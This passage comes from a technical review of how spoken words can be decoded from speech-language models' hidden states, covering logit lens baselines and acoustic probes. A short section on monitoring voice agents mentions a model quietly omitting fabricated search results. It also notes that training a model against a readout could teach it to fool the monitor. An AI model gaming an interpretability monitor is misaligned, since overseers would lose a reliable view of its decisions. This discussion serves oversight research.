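The interleaved models offer a direct comparison between spoken and unspoken words. Sternberg and colleagues searched for the word that comes next in the sentence, using the same method as for the current word. At the end of each prompt, they searched for the answer, which the recording leaves out. These are the logit lens results for their main model:

| Word searched for | Top candidate | In the top 10 | In the top 30 |
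| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current word | 37.2% | 61.9% | 73.8% |
| Next word | 10.3% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| Answer | 23.2% | 41.6% | 56.8% |

When the recording is "The capital of the United Kingdom is", for example, the states decode to "London". Answers are probably easier to find than next words because there is only one good candidate. After "United", the next word could be "Kingdom" or "States", and a model that predicts "States" is scored as wrong if the speaker says "Kingdom".

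The next-word figure may include some words the speaker had already begun. Whisper's word timings are approximate, so the last position of one word could contain the first sound of the next. The answers are better evidence because nobody says them at all.

Comparison words of similar frequency score much lower than the answers do. In models that started from random weights, also, only 5% to 7% of answers appear in the top ten. Still, "London" could appear either because the model is completing the sentence or because London is closely associated with the United Kingdom, just as "ocean" follows "shark" in Claude. A better comparison would use other answers from the same category. If "Paris" and "Madrid" came up nearly as often as "London", the readout would reflect the topic rather than a prediction. Sternberg and colleagues could easily check this, since their test of factual knowledge already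 includes suitable wrong answers.

Next-word information also appears in natural speech. The logit lens finds 27.1% of next words, compared with 71.7% of current words. The latent lens finds 20.0% of next words, compared with 6.4% of words of similar frequency.

A model that listens and speaks at the same time shows a similar pattern. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, a user asks PersonaPlex to compare energy sources and "explain their pros and cons". The model is silent at this point, yet its middle layers run ahead of the user:

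| User has just said | Middle layers decode to | User says next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| their | own, pro | pros |
| pros | and | and |
| and | con, cons | cons |

This example is a single sentence, and the stock phrase "pros and cons" is easy to predict from its first two words. The researchers also measured the probability that PersonaPlex's hidden states assign to the next piece of the user's audio. Averaged over 100 conversations, this probability stayed high in the middle layers while the user was talking and dropped quickly afterwards. This suggests that the model generally anticipates the user's speech, although the measurement covers units of sound rather than words.

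### The Nixon and Kennedy recordings

The Nixon recording comes with a written question about which president was forced to resign. Fan and colleagues consider this their best case because Qwen3-Omni failed to put the content into words in both its transcript and its free-form caption. The transcript was "The ote", and the caption mentioned a president, a politician and a senator but no Watergate, scandal or Nixon. Yet the audio positions decode to "water", "gate" and "scandal", and "president" and "Nixon" also rank first. "President" persists into the middle layers in Chinese, as *zǒngtǒng*.

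Although "Nixon" was one of the printed options, the model can't have copied it from there, because the audio comes before the question and options in the input, and each position has access only to earlier ones. For the same reason, it is hard to accept the description of these words as a hidden chain of reasoning that arrives at the answer. At the audio positions, the model has not yet received the question, so it can't have been trying to work out who resigned.

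The simplest explanation is that the speaker said "Watergate scandal", and perhaps "Nixon" too. Two neighbouring positions decode to "water" and "gate", as one would expect if the word was spoken. "Scandal" also ranks first from the earliest layers onwards, which suggests that it came from the speech encoder and wasn't inferred by the language model. This isn't conclusive, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. Fan and colleagues think the two failures make transcription unlikely, and they describe the transcript and the caption as independent. But the same model wrote both from the same encoder's output. The transcript breaks off after "The ote", so the model could easily have failed at writing the words out rather than at recognising them. Listening to the recording would settle the matter.

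The researchers acknowledge that the Kennedy recording is weaker evidence. The question asks for a US city, and the answer is Dallas. "Assassination" ranks first throughout the middle layers, but the model's transcript reads "the assassination of President John F.", so the speaker evidently said it. "Dallas" appears only in the last layers, at the position where the model is about to answer, and the researchers attribute it to the printed option.

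The remaining word, "Kennedy", appears in the last layers but is in neither the question nor the transcript. Fan and colleagues count it as going beyond the transcript, but it is very predictable after "John F.", and the speaker probably said it. The researchers report 34 audio positions for this recording. If those cover all of it, at 80 milliseconds each, the recording lasts 2.7 seconds, about how long it takes to say "the assassination of President John F. Kennedy".

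The other examples vary in how much they show about unspoken words:

| Recording | Decoded words | Did anyone say them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nixon | water, gate, scandal, president, Nixon | Unknown, but likely for some |
| Kennedy | assassination, president | Yes, according to the model's transcript |
| Kennedy | Kennedy | Probably |
| Speech that names an organ | kidney | Yes |
| A roar | lion | No |
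| A rolling skateboard | rolling, skate, skiing | No |

The recordings without speech provide the clearest cases of unspoken words. In the skateboard recording, the states at one audio position decode to the Chinese for "rolling", then to "skate" and "skateboard", and a few layers later to the Chinese for "skiing". "Skiing" never ranks first, and it soon disappears. It seems to be an association with a similar sport, like "whale" after "shark".

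Fan and colleagues picked these recordings to illustrate a range of behaviours, so the examples don't show how common each one is. For broader evidence, they replaced recordings with other sounds or silence, searched for unrelated words such as "banana", copied hidden states between runs and deleted layers.

The relevant concept appears at few of a recording's audio positions, such as 5 of 34 for "assassination". Transcription would produce about the same share, since a word spoken once fills only a few positions. If the states held the recording's topic, we might expect it to persist for longer, as the category of a list does in Claude. The low share therefore slightly favors transcription over a workspace.

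### Chinese words from English recordings

Many of the decoded words were not English, unlike a transcript of English speech. Of the top middle-layer readouts that Fan and colleagues counted across 948 recordings, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese, with no other language above 4.3%. In the readouts from one music recording, the word for "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

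Some Chinese tokens might rank highly whatever the input. To check this, the researchers compared recordings of different kinds. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first at least once in 30% of the music recordings and in 6% of the others. Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common in recordings of birdsong as in other recordings, so these words, at least, depend on what is in the recording.

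However, the 38.5% figure doesn't measure how often English speech decodes to Chinese, because 338 of the 948 recordings are music and some of the others are sounds such as birdsong. The only English in those inputs may be the written question, which comes after the audio. A piano piece, for example, contains no spoken word "music" for the model to keep or replace.

The mixture of Chinese and English in the decoded words may not be specific to audio. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, produces Chinese readouts in its middle layers when it reads English text. Qwen models are also trained on a lot of Chinese. One could test this by running the written transcripts through Qwen3-Omni and measuring the share of Chinese tokens in the readouts. If the share were about the same as for speech, the Chinese words would reflect how the language model handles English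 in general.

When a spoken word decodes to its Chinese equivalent, the state may still identify the word quite precisely. *Zǒngtǒng*, for example, is a good translation of "president". A list of such translations would be a poor English transcript, but it would match the speech much more closely than a general impression of the topic.

### A recording and its caption

Fan and colleagues also gave Qwen3-Omni the same questions twice, once with a recording and once with the model's own written caption of it. For a recording of a roar, the audio states decoded to "lion" and the model answered correctly. With the caption, "lion" hardly appeared outside the printed option, and the model answered "wolf". In other recordings, the audio states decoded to "priest" where the caption had only "father", and to "frustration" for a sarcastic voice.

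The researchers examined recordings for which the audio and the captions led to different results. In 27 cases that depended on the speaker's role, the right role appeared in 24 of the audio runs (88.9%) and 19 of the caption runs (70.4%). Of 39 emotional states decoded from the audio, 33 were missing from the caption runs. Over a standard set of 1,000 recordings, answers from audio were 7.6 percentage points more accurate than answers from captions.

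This shows that the audio states contain things the caption leaves out, but not that they contain things a transcript would leave out, because a caption also omits most of the words. "Priest" could come from the sound of the voice or from a sentence in which someone addresses a priest as "Father". The missing emotions are even less surprising, since the captions were designed to leave emotions out. A fairer comparison for speech would give the model an exact transcript.

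Fan and colleagues come close to this with spoken trivia questions, where the recording and the text contain the same words. The model did at least as well with text as with speech. In 87 cases, it answered correctly when given text but incorrectly when given speech. The correct answer was decodable in 83% of the text runs and 62% of the speech runs.

### Which findings conflict with latent transcription

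Most of these results are compatible with latent transcription. A state can help identify the current word and also contain a guess about the next one, a translation and a few associated ideas. However, the results show that not every highly ranked word can be read as something the speaker said, so they weaken the case for fidelity much more than the case for decodability.

The serious alternative is that the states hold only meanings, and the spoken word appears because it is the most natural label for its meaning. "Car" would then appear nearly as often when someone says "automobile" as when someone says "car". Comparing the spoken word with words of similar frequency can't rule this out, because those words don't share its meaning. Comparing it with synonyms would be a much harder test, but no published study appears to have done this.

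The best evidence against the alternative is the partial words that Sternberg and colleagues found, such as "why" for "white". These words are related only by sound, so a model that represented only meanings should not produce one for the other. But the examples are few and come from interleaved models. The Chinese words and the associations are reasons to suspect that Qwen3-Omni is different.

Timing could also help separate the explanations. A transcribed word should appear only after the speaker has begun to say it, whereas a word that reflects the topic could appear at any point once the topic is clear. Fan and colleagues use a scoring rule that ignores timing, but they name larger sets of recordings with word timings as a next step.

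### Reading the states to monitor a voice agent

Fan and colleagues suggest that such readouts could be used for monitoring. Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but a voice agent may answer or use a tool without writing any. A logit lens would show some of the concepts behind the decision before the agent acts, and it takes little compute, with one matrix multiplication for each position.

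There is some evidence that this can work for text models. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its reply without comment. Gurnee and colleagues report that its hidden states at the fabricated results decoded to "fake", "injection" and "fraud". They add that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might not show up in the readout.

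Nobody has shown the same for speech. Fan and colleagues did not test whether one can predict a tool call, a refusal or a fabricated answer from the states at audio positions, and they say this test should come first. They also want to repeat their results on more recordings with a more faithful lens.

Such a monitor would have to handle decoded words that were never spoken. If a caller asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, the states might well decode to "weapon", and a monitor that searched for that word would raise a false alarm. The trivia questions suggest that a monitor could also miss errors. In 62% of the spoken runs that ended in a wrong answer, the right answer was decodable, so someone who looked only at the readout could have thought the model had answered correctly.

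The researchers also have a second use in mind, which is to reward a model during training for what the readout shows. This could make the readout less useful as a monitor, because the model could learn to produce the right words in its middle layers without changing how it acts.

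## Whether the decoded words are an artefact of the vocabulary or the scoring

A decoder that can only output words will output words for any hidden state, even a vector of random numbers. If the scoring rule accepts a match at any position, in any layer and anywhere in the top ten, some spoken words will match by chance. The reported scores must therefore be clearly higher than chance to count as evidence that the spoken words can be decoded from the hidden states.

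### How many chances a word gets

In the tests by Sternberg and colleagues, a typical word gets 168 lists of ten candidates (one for each of six positions in 28 layers), or up to 1,680 chances to match. Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 text tokens, and the interleaved version adds 500 speech units. If every token were equally likely to come up and none came up twice, the lists would include the right one about 1.3% of the time. The main model scores 62% on the prompts.

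But some tokens are more common than others, so 1.3% is too low. The ten most common words make up roughly a quarter of English text. A broken decoder that returned those ten words for every state would find about a quarter of all spoken words without using the recording.

Even a slight preference for a word is enough. Suppose "the" appears in 1% of top-ten lists whatever the speaker says. A typical word gets 168 lists, so if the lists were independent, the chance that at least one contains "the" would be

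> 1 − 0.99^168 = 82%

Lists from neighbouring layers resemble each other, which lowers this figure, but it could still be far above 1.3%.

Lenses favour some words over others. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read one of four moves (left, up, right or down) from the hidden states of text models. In GPT-OSS-20B, "down" scored higher than the other three moves at 73% to 88% of positions across layers 11 to 16. The lens picked the correct move about 27% to 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

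### Comparison words of similar frequency

To control for word frequency, Sternberg and colleagues match each spoken word with 20 comparison words that are about as common in written text, and score them by the same rule. A decoder that favours common words should favour both the spoken words and the comparison words.

The comparison also allows a rough correction. Suppose a share t of the words is truly decodable, and the rest match by luck at the comparison words' rate, b. Then

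> recall = t + (1 − t) · b, so t = (recall − b) / (1 − b)

The table applies this to the main model's Recall@10.

| Recordings | Method | Spoken words | Comparison words | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Latent lens | 68.1% | 14.8% | 62.6% |
| Prompts | Linear probe | 87.7% | 9.3% | 86.4% |
| Natural speech | Latent lens | 40.3% | 6.3% | 36.3% |
| Natural speech | Linear probe | 89.4% | 8.2% | 88.5% |

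Chance accounts for only a few percentage points. The gap between spoken words and comparison words also holds in each of the seven collections of natural speech. The latent lens does worst on readings of Wikipedia articles, where it still finds 24.5% of spoken words, compared with 6.2% of comparison words.

The comparison words also help explain why the latent lens does worse on natural speech. Their score falls too, from 14.8% to 6.3%, as one would expect if the list of candidates is more than twice as long.

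The control is weakest for the most common words. The broken decoder's list of ten words would always include "the", but it could include at most nine of the 20 comparison words. The score for "the" would therefore be 100%, while the comparison score could not exceed 45%, and part of that difference would wrongly count as decoding. Separate scores for common and rare words would show how much this matters. This weakness can't explain examples like "Pakistan" and "teacher", which would not be on any list of the ten most common words.

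### The baseline for the logit lens

The baseline comparison matters most for the logit lens because, unlike a probe, the lens can't have learned to recognise words itself. Yet Sternberg and colleagues plot the lens's baseline without giving values, and describe it as substantially lower than the score for spoken words. The paper's first version reported a baseline of about zero, but this was for random words, so it is little evidence of the baseline for common ones.

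The two models that Sternberg and colleagues trained from random weights are a rough substitute. Neither ever ranks the right token first, so most of their matches further down the list are probably luck.

| Candidates per list | If all tokens were equally likely | Two models trained from random weights | Main model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.2% and 5.8% | 61.9% |
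| 30 | 3.9% | 15.6% and 25.3% | 73.8% |

With 30 candidates, the model trained on interleaved data finds 15.6% of the words being spoken, 21.4% of next words and 24.0% of answers. If it were recognising the speech, the rate should be highest for the spoken words. It seems more likely that certain common tokens keep appearing near the top.

Recall@30 therefore needs a larger correction than Recall@10. Setting b to the higher of the two models' scores gives the main model a corrected Recall@10 of about 60% and a corrected Recall@30 of about 65%. These are only estimates, because another model's biases may differ from the main model's.

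### Text tokens outnumber speech units

The finding that the middle layers favour text tokens needs a separate control, because text tokens outnumber speech units by about 256 to one. A state that gave every token equal probability would still give text 99.6% of the total.

The pattern is the same when only the 200 highest-scoring tokens are counted, so text's higher total doesn't come only from adding up thousands of tiny probabilities. But the limit doesn't correct for the vocabulary being mostly text, because a random ranking would still put about 199 text tokens in the top 200.

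Speech units dominate in the first and last layers despite being few, so the vocabulary doesn't force every state towards text. But text may dominate the middle layers partly because those states don't match any speech unit well. Passing random vectors of the same length through the output layer would give a baseline. Until someone does that, the recall of particular words is much better evidence than the total probability of text.

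The imbalance also affects where the logit lens finds words. When speech units fill the top ten in the early and late layers, they leave little room for words, so even chance matches would be concentrated in the middle layers. The latent lens and the probes choose only among text labels in every layer, and their recall also peaks in the middle, which is better evidence that the words are most readable there.

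### Different lists and different vocabularies

The latent lens and the probes also have shorter word lists than the logit lens, which could raise their scores. Restricting the logit lens to the same words could test this.

*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) ran a similar check on the final answers of language models that take audio, restricting the choice from 248,320 tokens to the letters of a multiple-choice question. Across 30 combinations of encoder and task, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.23 percentage points, because 98.5% of the models' answers were already letters. Retraining the output layer's rows for those letters raised accuracy by 30 to 78 points, so the problem was how the output layer ranked the letters rather than competition from other tokens. Restricting the vocabulary could matter much more in a middle layer, where many top candidates are unrelated tokens.

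The results also depend on the language model. When Krojer and colleagues compared image positions with input embeddings, they could interpret 34% to 62% of the positions in models built on OLMo, but fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The latent lens consistently gave higher figures. A low score from a single lens is therefore a poor measure of how much a model represents in words.

Similar rows in the output layer can cause another artefact. If a state points towards "skate", words with similar rows will also rise in the ranking. Fan and colleagues checked six unspoken associations in Qwen3-Omni and found that five were outside the 100 nearest neighbours of the word that seemed to prompt them. The exception was "skiing", the seventh nearest neighbour of "skate". A cutoff of 100 is rather narrow for a vocabulary of 152,064, since words slightly further away would also rise somewhat.

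### Where in a word the matches fall

Accepting a match at only one position gives the typical word 280 chances to match instead of 1,680. In the main model, this lowers Recall@10 from 61.7% to 33.9% if that position is the last and to 9.2% if it is the first.

The difference between the first and last positions is more informative than the overall drop. If the matches occurred independently by chance and were equally likely at each of six positions, a score of 61.7% would imply a match rate of about 14.8% at every position. There is no obvious reason for chance matches to be more common at the end of a word, but matches due to recognition should be, because the model has received more of the sound by then.

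Persistence is less useful as a control. Some words stay in the top ten for many consecutive layers, but each layer adds to the previous state instead of replacing it, so a chance match could also last several layers. The persistence figures would be more informative alongside the same count for comparison words.

A probability threshold would also exclude weak matches. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a logit-lens study of a multilingual text model, uses a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. At most ten tokens can each have a probability of at least 0.1, so for single tokens this threshold is at least as strict as a top-ten rule, and usually much stricter. But probabilities drift with depth, so the same threshold may be harder to reach in some layers than in others, which is why Fan and colleagues use ranks.

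### Unrelated words and swapped recordings

Fan and colleagues tested whether their lens would find any word they looked for. They searched ten recordings for ten unrelated words, including "banana", "guitar" and "umbrella". These words filled 0.12% of the cells in the middle layers, where a cell is one audio position in one layer. The true answers filled 1% to 34%, depending on the recording. The only visible exception was "trumpet", which filled 1.3% of cells in a recording of a whip crack.

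That is a large difference, but the researchers chose the recordings as illustrations and don't say that they matched the words for frequency. Their examples also count related forms and translations, such as "lions" for "lion" and *música* for "music". The unrelated words had fewer chances to match if only one form of each was counted.

The Chinese readouts are better controlled for word frequency, since words such as the Chinese for "music" are decoded far more often from recordings that fit them than from others.

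The most direct test keeps the text identical and changes only the recording. Fan and colleagues took 140 recordings, 83 of sounds and 57 of speech, each with a written question and four options. They played the real recording, another one from the same category, or silence. The readout's answer was the option whose first token ranked highest at any audio position in a band of layers.

The correct option was in some positions on the list more often than others, so always choosing the most common position would be right about 46% of the time. The researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which gives each position equal weight and on which guessing scores 25%.

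| Layers | Real recording | Mismatched recording | Silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

The question and options come after the audio, so they can't affect the states at the audio positions. Silent clips of the same length, with the same earlier text, give the same states whatever the options are. Fan and colleagues treat the silent score as the effect of the printed text, but that can't be right for the question and options.

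The silent score measures how often the model's default ranking of tokens happens to place the correct option above the others. If "music" ranks above "train" during silence, the readout will select "music" over "train" in every question that offers both. The score will be above chance if the correct answers tend to rank highly by default, which may be why it is 38.0% in the early layers.

The claim that the sound's contribution is clearest in the middle layers relies on a comparison with silence. The gap between real audio and silence grows from 3.0 points in the early layers to 18.2 in the middle ones because the score for silence falls, while the score for real audio hardly changes. That fall could just mean that the default ranking is different in the middle layers. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but their result also uses silence as the baseline.

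The mismatched recordings are a better control than silence. They contain sound and have nearly as many audio positions as the real recordings, 43.6 on average against 47.9. Silence has fewer positions, which gives each word fewer chances at a good rank. In the middle layers, the real recordings score 7.8 points higher than the mismatched ones (p = 0.015), a difference of about 11 of the 140 recordings. The gap is 9.2 points in the early layers and 22.6 in the late ones. The readout therefore depends on the sound, but this comparison doesn't show that the middle layers have a special role.

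The effect is also modest for a typical recording. The correct answer's median rank is 2,297 with the real recording, 5,040 with a mismatched one and 26,241 with silence. The striking examples, in which the answer ranks first, are therefore not typical.

### Missing controls

None of these swaps tests transcription directly, because the researchers search for the answer to a question, not each spoken word. A direct test would swap two recordings that differ in one word, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is", and check whether "France" disappears from the readout when the speaker says "Spain". Sternberg and colleagues have prompts of this kind, but they compare words within a recording instead of swapping recordings. Fan and colleagues swap recordings but don't compare each answer with words of similar frequency. Billa does neither for the logit lens, and uses Whisper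 as a control only for the probes. The nearest-token comparison by Ògúnrèmí and colleagues has no chance baseline.

For probes, learning is harder to rule out than chance, because a probe that had itself learned to recognise words from sound would also score far higher on spoken words than on comparison words.

Training a linear probe directly on the speech units would help to test this. The probe should receive a run of recent units, because a hidden state also draws on earlier positions. The units already contain all the information about the spoken word, so the probe would measure how much of it a linear classifier can use. The language model's layers would have added little if the probe identified 80% of the words, but would be mainly responsible for making the words readable if it identified 20%.

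An untrained model would provide another baseline. Even with random weights, its layers mix each speech unit with the ones before it, and a probe might recover quite a few words from the result. Sternberg and colleagues started some models from random weights but then trained them on speech, so the trained models can't serve as this baseline. Running the same probe on those models before training would show how many words it can find when the model has learned nothing.

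## What remains of the sound besides the words

If a probe can learn to recognise words from sound, some of the words researchers find in hidden states may just be leftover sound patterns. Alternatively, transcription may discard the sound, so that a model that has worked out the words can no longer tell how the speaker said them. Both could be partly true, in different models or in different layers of the same model.

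### Why sound and words are hard to tell apart

A word largely determines how it sounds. Vowels are louder than most consonants, and "s" and "f" have no pitch because the vocal cords don't vibrate. A probe could therefore predict loudness fairly well from a hidden state that held only the identity of the current speech sound. Conversely, a detailed record of the sound can be enough for a trained probe to identify the word.

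Words and tone of voice are correlated too. People usually say "get out" angrily, and a sentence that starts with "where" is usually a question. A probe that seems to detect anger in the voice may be detecting angry words instead.

Researchers can deal with this by using recordings in which people say the same words in different tones, or by measuring what each feature adds after accounting for the others.

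### Loudness and pitch by layer

Billa instead trained separate linear probes for loudness (energy) and pitch. The scores are R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

| Layer | Qwen2-Audio loudness | Qwen2-Audio pitch | Ultravox loudness | Ultravox pitch | Whisper encoder loudness | Whisper encoder pitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
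| 0 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 31 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Transcription clearly doesn't remove loudness. Pitch does become harder to read, which Billa attributes to the models losing finer acoustic detail as they build up text. The timing in Qwen2-Audio fits this explanation, since most of the decline comes between layers 8 and 24, as decoded words begin to match the transcript. Ultravox fits it poorly, because pitch was already hard to read at the first layer, long before any words appeared, and its readability hardly changed after that.

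Some of the missing pitch may also still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Erasing loudness and pitch

Billa tested whether the models need this information by removing it with LEACE, which changes hidden states just enough that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property. Erasing loudness and pitch together removes two directions, and Billa did this at nine layers at once. As a control, Billa removed 159 random directions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

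| Task | Voices | Ultravox, sound erased | Ultravox, random | Qwen2-Audio, sound erased | Qwen2-Audio, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topic | Synthetic | −12.9 | −4.0 | −5.5 | −6.6 |
| Sentiment | Synthetic | −15.7 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Commonsense question | Synthetic | −19.6 | −11.8 | −6.5 | −12.6 |
| Emotion | Natural | −3.1 | −21.9 | −18.0 | −24.4 |
| Sarcasm | Natural | −4.0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

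Erasing loudness and pitch in Ultravox did far more harm to the news task than to the emotion task, even though they should matter most for emotion and least for the topic of a news item. Billa suspects that the synthetic voices caused this. Their prosody (the pitch, timing and stress of speech) is less natural, so the eraser may have removed by-products of the synthesis along with the loudness and pitch. Alternatively, the erasure may also act on the text tokens the model generates, where the same two directions may encode something unrelated to sound.

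Billa concludes from Ultravox's small drop on emotion that the model has the acoustic information but doesn't use it. Qwen2-Audio's larger drop could mean that it does use this information, but random erasure caused an even larger drop, and Billa warns that emotion seems fragile under any disturbance. Random erasure is also a poor control because it removes 159 directions, while the acoustic eraser removes two. A fairer control would remove two directions that are unrelated to sound but along which the states vary just as much.

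The eraser also lowered the score of Billa's character probe in Qwen2-Audio, by up to 0.25 at layer 8, about half of the original 0.49. Billa attributes this entanglement of sound and text to cross-attention, which Qwen2-Audio doesn't have. A simpler explanation is that the probe's predictions relied partly on how the words sounded. The logit lens shows almost no words at layer 8, so there was probably little text there for the eraser to damage.

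This is the best evidence that some apparent text is residual sound, but it applies to a trained probe in early layers, not to the words that the output layer decodes later.

In Ultravox, erasing the two sound directions changed the character probe's score by less than 0.03. This is weak evidence about the early layers, where the score was already close to zero. At the last layer, where the score was 0.20 before the erasure, it suggests that the spelling doesn't depend on those directions.

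### The encoding probe

An ordinary probe predicts a feature from the hidden state. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse this. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden state from a list of features, and they score it by the share of the variation in the states that it fails to explain:

> unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total squared variation = 1 − R²

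They then leave out one set of features, fit the probe again and see how much worse it gets:

> contribution of a feature = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all features

Suppose all the features together leave 40% of the variation unexplained. If this rises to 52% without the speech sounds and to 43% without loudness and pitch, the two groups contribute 12 and 3 percentage points respectively. Variation that both groups can explain is credited to neither, because when one is left out, the other still explains it.

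Shen and colleagues use five sets of features:

- acoustics, with 25 measurements that include loudness and pitch
- the probability of each speech sound at that moment
- the speaker's identity
- grammar
- a vector of 100 numbers for the current word

The tests used about 230,000 short frames from audiobook recordings. In the speech encoder wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds and acoustics each contributed more than speaker identity. An ordinary probe's accuracy on a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much of the state that feature accounts for.

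After training for speech recognition, speaker identity contributed less than in the original encoder, while words and grammar contributed more. In the upper layers, the contribution of speech sounds also increased as that of acoustics fell. This supports a moderate version of the idea that transcription discards the sound, but an ordinary probe could still identify speakers better than chance in the recogniser's top layers.

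The word vectors also explained part of the hidden state that the acoustics and speech sounds didn't, which is evidence that apparent words aren't only sound. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the acoustic features cover just 20 milliseconds, while the hidden state also reflects the sound before and after. The word vectors could be helping the probe only because a word predicts those surrounding sounds. Adding acoustic features from the whole word would close this gap.

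The size of a feature set also affects its measured contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the same number as the acoustics, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution. Comparing one feature across models is therefore safer than ranking different features within a model.

This study uses speech models (versions of wav2vec2, HuBERT and WavLM) and text models (BERT and its relatives), but no speech-language models. The method would work just as well on the audio positions of Qwen2-Audio or Ultravox, but no one appears to have published an attempt.

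### Emotion becomes readable late

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to look for properties of the sound in the models DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio. They gave each model a recording and a prompt that ended with words such as "The speaker's emotion is". At each layer, they read the hidden state at "is" and checked whether the right label scored higher than the other possible labels. They used 500 recordings for each property.

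To summarise where a label becomes readable, they averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers that beat guessing by more. The table gives this average and the accuracy of the final answers.

| Model | Gender, 2 options | Language, 8 options | Emotion, 5 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeSTA2 | Layer 23.9, 85.0% | Layer 26.2, 91.5% | Layer 28.8, 33.5% |
| Qwen-Audio | Layer 25.6, 67.5% | Layer 28.0, 88.7% | Layer 30.9, 43.2% |
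| Qwen2-Audio | Layer 24.4, 86.2% | Layer 28.6, 90.5% | Layer 29.9, 64.4% |

Emotion becomes readable last in every model. In Qwen2-Audio, which has 32 layers, this happens very close to the output. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a property becomes readable earlier, the model has more layers left to refine its answer and so answers more accurately. DeSTA2 was more accurate on properties that became readable earlier (a correlation of −0.75 between layer and accuracy). In the other two models, the correlation was significant only after the researchers excluded gender.

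They also compared recordings that a model got right with those it got wrong. For right answers, the correct label became more readable with depth. For wrong answers, its readability often peaked in some layer and then fell sharply. The fall suggests that later layers destroyed what earlier ones had found, but part of the pattern follows from sorting the recordings by the model's answer. The last layer determines that answer, so the correct label's readability must end at zero in the wrong group, whatever happened in earlier layers. Even lucky guesses in the middle layers would produce a peak and a fall.

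Blocking the last position's access to the audio was a better test of whether the models use the sound. Accuracy dropped notably in most cases, so the models weren't relying only on information already passed to earlier words in the prompt. The audio positions must still have held information about the speaker or the sound when the models answered. The study doesn't show where that information was, because it read hidden states only at the end of the prompt.

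### The same words in a different tone

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, August 2026) largely avoids the correlation between words and tone. In one set of 430 recordings, people read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" as a statement or a question. The wording is the same in both versions, except in one of the three sentence pairs, which changes "we" to "you". In another set, called VESUS, ten actors spoke more than 250 neutral phrases in different emotions, so the words give no clue to the emotion.

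The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, NVIDIA's Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. First, they trained a linear probe on the adapter's output, to see whether the tone reached the language model at all. They then compared each model's answers under three conditions: with only the written transcript, with the audio, and with a transcript plus a written cue such as "(asking a question)". The measure of use is

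> share of the gap closed = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

On another set of emotional recordings, for example, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.159 from the transcript, 0.371 from the audio and 0.970 with the cue. The audio therefore closed 26% (0.212 / 0.811) of the gap between the transcript score and the score with the cue.

| Model | Probe, question or statement | Probe, four emotions | Gap closed, question or statement | Gap closed, four emotions |
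| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81% | 71% | 36% | 24% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 71% | 69% | 30% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 76% | 72% | 0% | 59% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 79% | 42% | 31% | 16% |

The emotion columns show results on VESUS. The baselines are probes on audio components with random weights, which scored 51% to 58% on questions and 38% to 43% on emotions. Every score in the table is better than its baseline except Phi-4-Multimodal's emotion score.

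DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" to every recording unless the cue was written out, even though a linear classifier could perfectly separate questions from statements using the hidden state from which it answered. Audio-Flamingo-3 did much better on CREMA-D, another collection of acted emotions, where the audio closed 92% of the gap.

The researchers could fairly test 11 combinations of model and recordings, and they classify seven as cases where the model represents the tone correctly but underuses it. The gap may exaggerate the problem, because the cue practically gives the model the answer, while a real voice can be ambiguous. Comparing the model's answers with what a classifier can extract is more convincing. On VESUS, a linear classifier reading Audio-Flamingo-3's hidden states recovered 1.55 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four emotions, but the model itself named the right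 emotion only 57% of the time.

Phi-4-Multimodal seems to weaken information about emotion before it reaches the language model. On CREMA-D, probe accuracy peaked at 84% halfway through the encoder, then fell to 76% at its last layer and 54% after the adapter. Peng and Nuchged classify this as a failure of perception. But a classifier extracted 0.93 of 2 bits from a late layer of the language model, and that information must have come through the adapter. The probe averaged the adapter's output over the whole recording, so it may have missed patterns over time.

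### Pushing the answer towards the tone

Peng and Nuchged then edited the hidden state at the position where the model answers. They took the average state for one tone, subtracted the average for the opposite tone, and added a multiple of the difference:

> new state = old state + α · ( average for "angry" − average for "neutral" )

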